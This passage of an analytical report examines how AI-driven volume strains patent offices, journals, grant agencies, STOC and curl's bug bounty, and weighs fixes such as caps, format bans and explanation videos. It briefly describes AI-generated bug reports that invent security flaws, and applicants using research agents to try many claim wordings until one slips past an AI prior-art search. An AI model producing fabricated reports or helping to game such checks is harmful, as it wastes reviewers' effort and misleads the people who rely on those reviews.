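Better tools could ease the conflict between speed and care. Barry Schindler, the acting US commissioner for patents, said in October 2026 that giving examiners AI agents could shorten review to one year (reported in Graham 2026, *USPTO looks to AI agents to ease examiner workloads*). This is an official's hope, and faster reviews could be better or worse than slow ones.

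A year earlier, the office had started a pilot in which software searches for prior art and sends the applicant up to ten documents before an examiner reviews the application. An honest applicant who learns that the coating already exists can narrow the claims or give up, which saves time for both the applicant and the examiner. The pilot's effect on quality may be hard to determine, because GAO found in 2025 that the office had not evaluated the outcomes of seven of its 14 pilot programmes.

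The same list would be useful to an applicant who wanted to get past the search. Suppose the software misses the most damaging document for 5% of possible wordings of a claim. A research agent with access to the software, or to a good imitation, could try 50 wordings. If each had an independent chance, the probability that at least one would escape is

1 − 0.95^50 ≈ 92%

The claim would cover the same coating in all 50 versions, and every word could be true, so this would be gaming rather than fraud.

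The office can make this harder by adding a second, unrelated search tool. If each tool independently misses 5% of wordings, a wording escapes both only 0.25% of the time, and an applicant who tries 50 wordings has about a 12% chance of getting one past both. Two tools built on similar language models will miss many of the same wordings, so the benefit would be smaller. The office could also limit how often an applicant can run the search, keep one tool secret, and have examiners restate each claim in plain terms before searching. Drafting around a search is also risky for the applicant, because a judge may later read the odd wording narrowly.

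De Rassenfosse, Jaffe and Wasserman doubt that patent offices will ever have tools as good as those of the best applicants. They also expect the law to keep a person in charge of each decision, which limits how much AI can speed up examination. One of their suggestions is to make applicants search the prior art and identify the closest documents, since an AI system that produces inventions has presumably processed them already. But applicants gain nothing from a search that defeats their own application. They can also hide a damaging thesis in a list of 3,000 documents, and examiners already receive so many references from applicants that they often ignore them.

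### Japan's ban on one claim format

Simple rules that a computer can check have a better record. Most patents contain dependent claims, which add a feature to an earlier claim. Claim 2 might add a copper backing to the electrode of claim 1. In Japan, applicants used to write claims that referred to several earlier claims, such as "the electrode of any of claims 1 to 4", even when those earlier claims also referred to several others.

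If every claim refers to all the earlier ones, each covers as many versions of the invention as all the earlier claims combined. The count starts 1, 1, 2, 4, 8 and keeps doubling, so claim 20 alone covers 2^18, or 262,144 versions. APAA (2022), an association of Asian patent attorneys, explains that an examiner had to understand all the possible combinations. The United States, South Korea and China already prohibited this format.

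Japan banned multi-multi claims for applications filed from April 2022. Under the Japan Patent Office's *Restriction of Multi-Multi Claims* (2023), examiners reject a claim in the banned format, and any claim that refers to it, without checking those claims for anything else. The office also gave applicants a free program that finds such claims before filing. The program runs offline, so applicants don't have to send unpublished inventions over the internet.

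About 65% of applications contained the banned format before the rule. The share fell to 6.0% in the rule's first month and about 3% a year later. By 2025 it was about 2.6%, according to Sonoda & Kobayashi. Applicants could tell exactly what the rule required, check their drafts in seconds and comply with little effort, and applications that ignored the rule were certain to be rejected. Few of the other fixes have any of these features.

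These figures measure compliance with the ban, and nobody has shown how many hours it saved examiners. Applicants can still write out the combinations they want as separate claims, which takes a person an afternoon and an agent a few seconds. Applications derived from filings made before April 2022 can also keep the old format.

The ban also did not limit the number of applications. It was already in force when SoftBank began filing in bulk and during the surge of December 2025. An office could set similar limits on pages or claims, but a research agent would meet them every time. A format check of the text cannot show whether a scooter maker has any use for the coating.

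## Papers, grants and bug bounties under the same pressure

Journals, grant agencies and software projects also reward discoveries, and AI has made it easier to produce submissions for them to judge, too. They can change their rules faster than patent law changes, so some have already tried fixes.

| Reward | What the public wants | What earns the reward | What AI made cheap | Who bears the cost of checking |
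|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published papers | Reliable findings that people understand | Acceptance by reviewers, and often a high count of papers | Analysing data, proving theorems, writing | Reviewers and later readers |
| Research grants | Good original research | A high score for a written plan | Writing the plan | Scientists who review plans |
| Bug bounties | Safer software | A flaw that the project confirms | Searching code and writing reports | The project's maintainers |
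| Patents | Useful inventions | Claims that pass the legal tests | Listing variants and drafting | Examiners and competitors |

### Formulaic papers from one health survey

The US National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES) collects interview and examination data from around 10,000 people in each two-year round. The data are public, and free software can fetch and analyse them, so a researcher can pick one possible cause and one illness, test whether they are correlated, and write up the result without meeting a patient.

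*Explosion of formulaic research articles, including inappropriate study designs and false discoveries* (Suchak, Aliu and colleagues, 2025) reports 341 formulaic papers. Journals published about 4 a year from 2014 to 2021, then 33 in 2022, 82 in 2023 and 190 in 2024 up to 9 October.

AI writing tools can't explain the start of this rise, because ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022. Suchak and colleagues infer that these tools may explain much of the later growth, but they did not measure AI use in the papers. Ready-made code probably helped, and paper mills, which sell manuscripts to people who need publications, may have too. From 2021 onwards, 292 of 316 papers had a primary author in China, compared with 2 of 25 before. Suchak and colleagues suggest that incentives there may be part of the reason, as they were with patent subsidies.

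A collection of papers can be misleading even if each paper is honest. The 341 papers covered 169 possible causes and 138 health conditions, which makes 23,322 possible pairs. Even if no pair were linked, testing them all with the usual 5% rate of false alarms would produce about 1,166 publishable results.

Suchak and colleagues took 28 papers that each linked something to depression and applied a standard correction for testing many ideas on the same data. Only 13 of the links remained statistically significant. The link with muscle mass did not, although chance alone would produce it less than 1% of the time in a single test. The correction may be too lenient, because it accounts for only the 28 published links and not any that researchers tested and dropped.

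Many papers also repeat each other. *Dramatic increases in redundant publications in the Generative AI era* identified 411 NHANES papers that studied the same cause and illness as at least one other paper. Of these, 12 were from 2022 and 198 from 2024. The total number of NHANES papers only doubled over that time, so the survey's growing popularity doesn't account for the increase.

Suchak and colleagues want editors to reject formulaic papers before peer review. They also want data providers to give each project a number that its papers must quote, as the large British health database UK Biobank does. But project numbers may not be enough. *Journal of Global Health’s Guidelines for Reporting Analyses of Big Data Repositories* cites warnings about a wave of low-quality genetic studies based on UK Biobank, even though researchers have to apply for access to its data. Byrne and Stender (2025),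 in *More science friction for less science fiction*, support adding such obstacles, but nobody has yet shown how many weak papers they stop.

### STOC's cap and video rule

Statistics can expose a weak health paper, but a correct proof is harder to reject, even if its authors can't explain it. The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, had about 800 submissions in each of its last two editions, and its public list for 2027 has 1,665.

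STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* says that AI has made it much easier to solve important open problems without understanding them. The organisers worry about talks whose speakers cannot answer basic questions. For 2027 they therefore limited each person to five submissions, required authors' names on submissions, which used to be anonymous, and made every submission public. An author must also record a 20-to-30-minute video explaining the work. Authors and reviewers may both use AI.

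There is no sign that these rules reduced the number of papers. The organisers had expected 1,200 to 1,600 submissions, or perhaps many more without the rules, and they received 1,665 with the rules in place. Submissions to STOC rose by about 108%, compared with 50% at SODA and 66% at ITCS, two other theory conferences. STOC might have received still more without the cap. Fewer than 1,665 papers may be under review, because STOC treats a paper as withdrawn if its video didn't arrive by 16 November.

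A cap on papers per author, such as STOC's, doesn't stop a thousand newcomers from submitting one weak paper each. ICLR, a large machine learning conference, attributes much of the recent growth in its field to papers by people who are not qualified to review. About 20% of its 2026 submissions had no author among its reviewers. ICLR rejected a quarter of these without a full review and accepted the rest at about half the rate of papers whose authors did review.

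The video requirement is better targeted, because an author who understands a proof can record an explanation in an afternoon, while one who got it from a chatbot may need weeks to learn it. Checking also takes fairly little time. At 25 minutes each, all 1,665 videos would take about 694 hours to watch, or about seven hours for each of the 99 people on the committee. Under STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, the presenter must be visible and can't be AI-generated. Reviewers don't have to watch the videos, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk alone.

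In *The New STOC Rules for the AI Era*, Fortnow and Gasarch (2026) think faking such a video with AI would cost too much for now. They also worry that reviewers will mark down non-native English speakers. STOC will announce its decisions in February 2027, so it is too early to know whether the videos helped anyone tell the two kinds of author apart.

Fortnow and Gasarch also point out that the cap might hurt students whose adviser is very active. An adviser who has written one paper with each of eight students can submit only five of the papers. The other three students have to wait, send their papers elsewhere or ask for an exception, which STOC allows. Leaving the adviser's name off would avoid the cap but would be dishonest if the adviser had done part of the work.

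### Three papers per job candidate

People submit so many papers partly because universities count them. *How Will We Judge?* (Fortnow, 2026) quotes a hiring proposal from a group of theory faculty. Committees would consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onwards, chosen by the candidate, and any number of earlier ones. They would also test more thoroughly whether the candidate understands those works, for example by asking for a blackboard talk.

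This is gentler than STOC's cap because researchers can still publish as many papers as they like, though papers beyond the third won't help them much in getting the job. It still rewards volume somewhat, since a candidate with 40 papers has more to choose their best three from. That does little harm if the committee can recognise good work, but if it can't, the candidate will choose the three that look most impressive.

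Huiberts writes in *The New Hiring/Job Search Meta* that many European employers already ask for three papers, and that the main German and Dutch funding agencies also judge researchers on a few selected publications. So the idea is practical, though Huiberts gives no data on whether it leads to better appointments. It also depends on someone reading the papers. When Fortnow chaired a department, candidates had to upload a single paper, and Fortnow is not sure it always got read.

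### Solved problems and understanding

In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, made a similar complaint about AI companies in a declaration titled *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accept that AI can now solve major problems, but argue that solving them is only a proxy for understanding and that companies harm mathematics by treating famous problems as a benchmark.

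Solving a famous problem used to be a good proxy for producing ideas that others could use, because it usually took people years and they developed such ideas along the way. A month after the declaration, OpenAI released 372 mathematical results on one day. They included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems it is hard to find approximate answers even slightly better than those known methods give. A computer has checked the proof, but Aaronson wrote the next day in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that people had understood almost none of the 372 proofs. Aaronson's wife, Dana Moshkovitz, had worked for many years towards proving the conjecture and found the paper impossible to read without AI's help.

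The proof is still valuable because researchers now know that some better approximation methods almost certainly don't exist, and they can stop looking for them. Specialists began studying the proofs at once and may come to understand them. But they have to do that work themselves, while OpenAI already has the credit for the solution.

Another risk is that people will choose research questions because a machine can answer them. According to UC San Diego, this is one of the concerns behind the Leiden Declaration, a set of minimum standards that many mathematicians support. Rules for conference authors or job candidates have little effect on a company that publishes results on its own website.

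### Six grant applications a year

A grant pays for research that hasn't happened yet, so reviewers judge a written plan. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, found that AI tools had enabled some scientists to submit more than 40 different applications in one round. Since the round of 25 September 2025, NIH (2025) has accepted at most six applications per calendar year from each principal investigator, the scientist who leads a project.

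The cap can make careful applications worthwhile again. Suppose, using invented figures, that a hasty AI-written application has a 2% chance of success and a careful one has a 10% chance. A scientist who sends 40 hasty applications has a 55% chance of winning at least one grant. If the scientist can send only six, the chance is 11% with hasty applications and 47% with careful ones.

NIH also refuses to consider applications that AI has substantially developed. That rule is much harder to enforce than the limit of six applications, because a reviewer can't be sure who wrote a paragraph. A laboratory could get around the limit by putting colleagues' names on extra applications, but this is risky because the person named has to lead the project if NIH funds it.

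NIH reports that relatively few scientists averaged more than six applications a year, so the cap stops few productive people but can't have reduced the total much. It mainly protects against a future in which many people submit 40 a year. The scientists it does affect may have good reasons for applying often. Resubmissions count towards the limit, so a scientist with three good projects who has to revise each once uses up the year's allowance. There are no good figures yet on whether the cap has saved reviewers time or improved the applications.

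### Why curl stopped paying for bug reports

curl is a free program for transferring data over the internet. It runs in phones, cars and games consoles, and its founder, Daniel Stenberg, puts the number of installations at perhaps thirty billion. The project used to pay a bounty for security flaws that its maintainers confirmed. That test was much closer to what the public wants than a patent examiner's, but the bounty still failed, because a bad report cost almost nothing to send.

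Say a confirmed flaw earns $500 and a chatbot's report costs $1 to produce. Sending it is worthwhile if it has even a 1 in 500 chance of being right. If a maintainer needs an hour to reject each bad report, the project could spend about 500 hours for every flaw it finds this way. (These numbers are invented.)

In one week of December 2025, curl received twelve reports through HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, and Stenberg (2025) wrote that the maintainers had confirmed none of them. According to LWN, Stenberg had already tried several remedies. A form asking whether reporters had used AI worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting it. Banning people did little because they could open a new account the next day. In January 2026 seven reports arrived within sixteen hours, according to ITPro's *curl open source bug bounty program scrapped*, and curl ended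 the bounty at the end of the month. TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop* quotes the project's explanation that bounties create "too strong incentives to find and make up 'problems' in bad faith".

By April the made-up reports had practically disappeared. The maintainers were confirming at least 15% to 16% of reports, a share no lower than before the flood of AI reports, according to *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026). But reports were arriving about twice as fast as in 2025, so ending the payments did not reduce the workload for long.

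These are the best before-and-after figures for any of the fixes here, but they don't show that ending the bounty worked. curl had also moved its reports to another platform and back, and AI tools were improving quickly. AI had already found all three flaws that curl was preparing to announce in mid-December, while the bounty still existed. In Elektroniktidningen's *New problem*, Stenberg attributes the better reports mostly to better tools. Maintainers of many other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told him they had seen the same change, which curl's decision can hardly have caused.

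The main problem now is reports that are true but trivial. In November 2026 an AI scanner run by Anthropic sent curl 45 claimed security flaws. Stenberg reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the maintainers confirmed 5, classed 36 as ordinary bugs and dismissed 4. Many were problems no user had ever run into. But the same scanner had earlier found one of the worst flaws in curl in years, so the project can't ignore AI reports.

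Patent examiners may see the same change as agents improve, with fewer applications for things that don't work and more for things that work but that nobody needs, like the hafnium coating. curl has responded to trivial reports by narrowing its definition of a security flaw, much as a patent office might apply a stricter test for the inventive step. But curl can only narrow the definition so far, because people can appeal to have a real flaw officially listed.

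curl also took a break. It accepted no security reports in July 2026, and Stenberg called this possibly the project's best decision in a long while. Since late October it has handled all but the most serious reports in public, so that outsiders can help to assess them. This gives attackers a little more time to exploit minor flaws before a fix is ready.

### What patent offices could copy

A patent office couldn't close for July, because applicants would lose their filing dates. It also couldn't drop the reward, as curl did. People still report bugs to curl for other reasons, but a drug company is unlikely to pay for trials without some protection from copies. Ending a bounty is more like ending China's patent subsidies, which paid people on top of the value of the patent.

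Personal caps on patent applications would be easy to evade because a company can own patents under any number of inventors' names. By contrast, a university hires one person, and a grant has a named leader. If Japan had limited each inventor to five applications, SoftBank would have needed 2,120 names for its 10,600 applications published in 2025. A large company has that many employees, and SoftBank also collects ideas from students.

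The office could instead cap each company's total, but companies differ in size far more than people do. A limit of 100 applications a year would be generous for a small battery maker but far too low for Toyota, which files thousands.

Asking inventors to explain their inventions on video seems more promising. Watching a 25-minute video would take an examiner about 2% of the 20 hours assumed earlier for each application. The chemist who glances at an agent's coating for ten minutes and signs as the inventor would have to study it first. If that took four hours at $100 an hour, the cost of an application would rise from $1,000 to $1,400, and the company in the earlier example would file 627 applications instead of 717. The reduction is small, but the video would also give the office some evidence of whether the chemist had a definite idea of the invention, as US law requires. It would not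 show that the invention is useful to anyone, because a chemist can understand a coating that nobody needs.

Per-person caps work because one person can do only a limited amount of good work in a year, so a scientist who sends 40 grant applications is probably not thinking hard about each. Research agents may raise that limit. If an honest scientist with good tools can plan ten worthwhile projects a year, a cap of six will block four of them.
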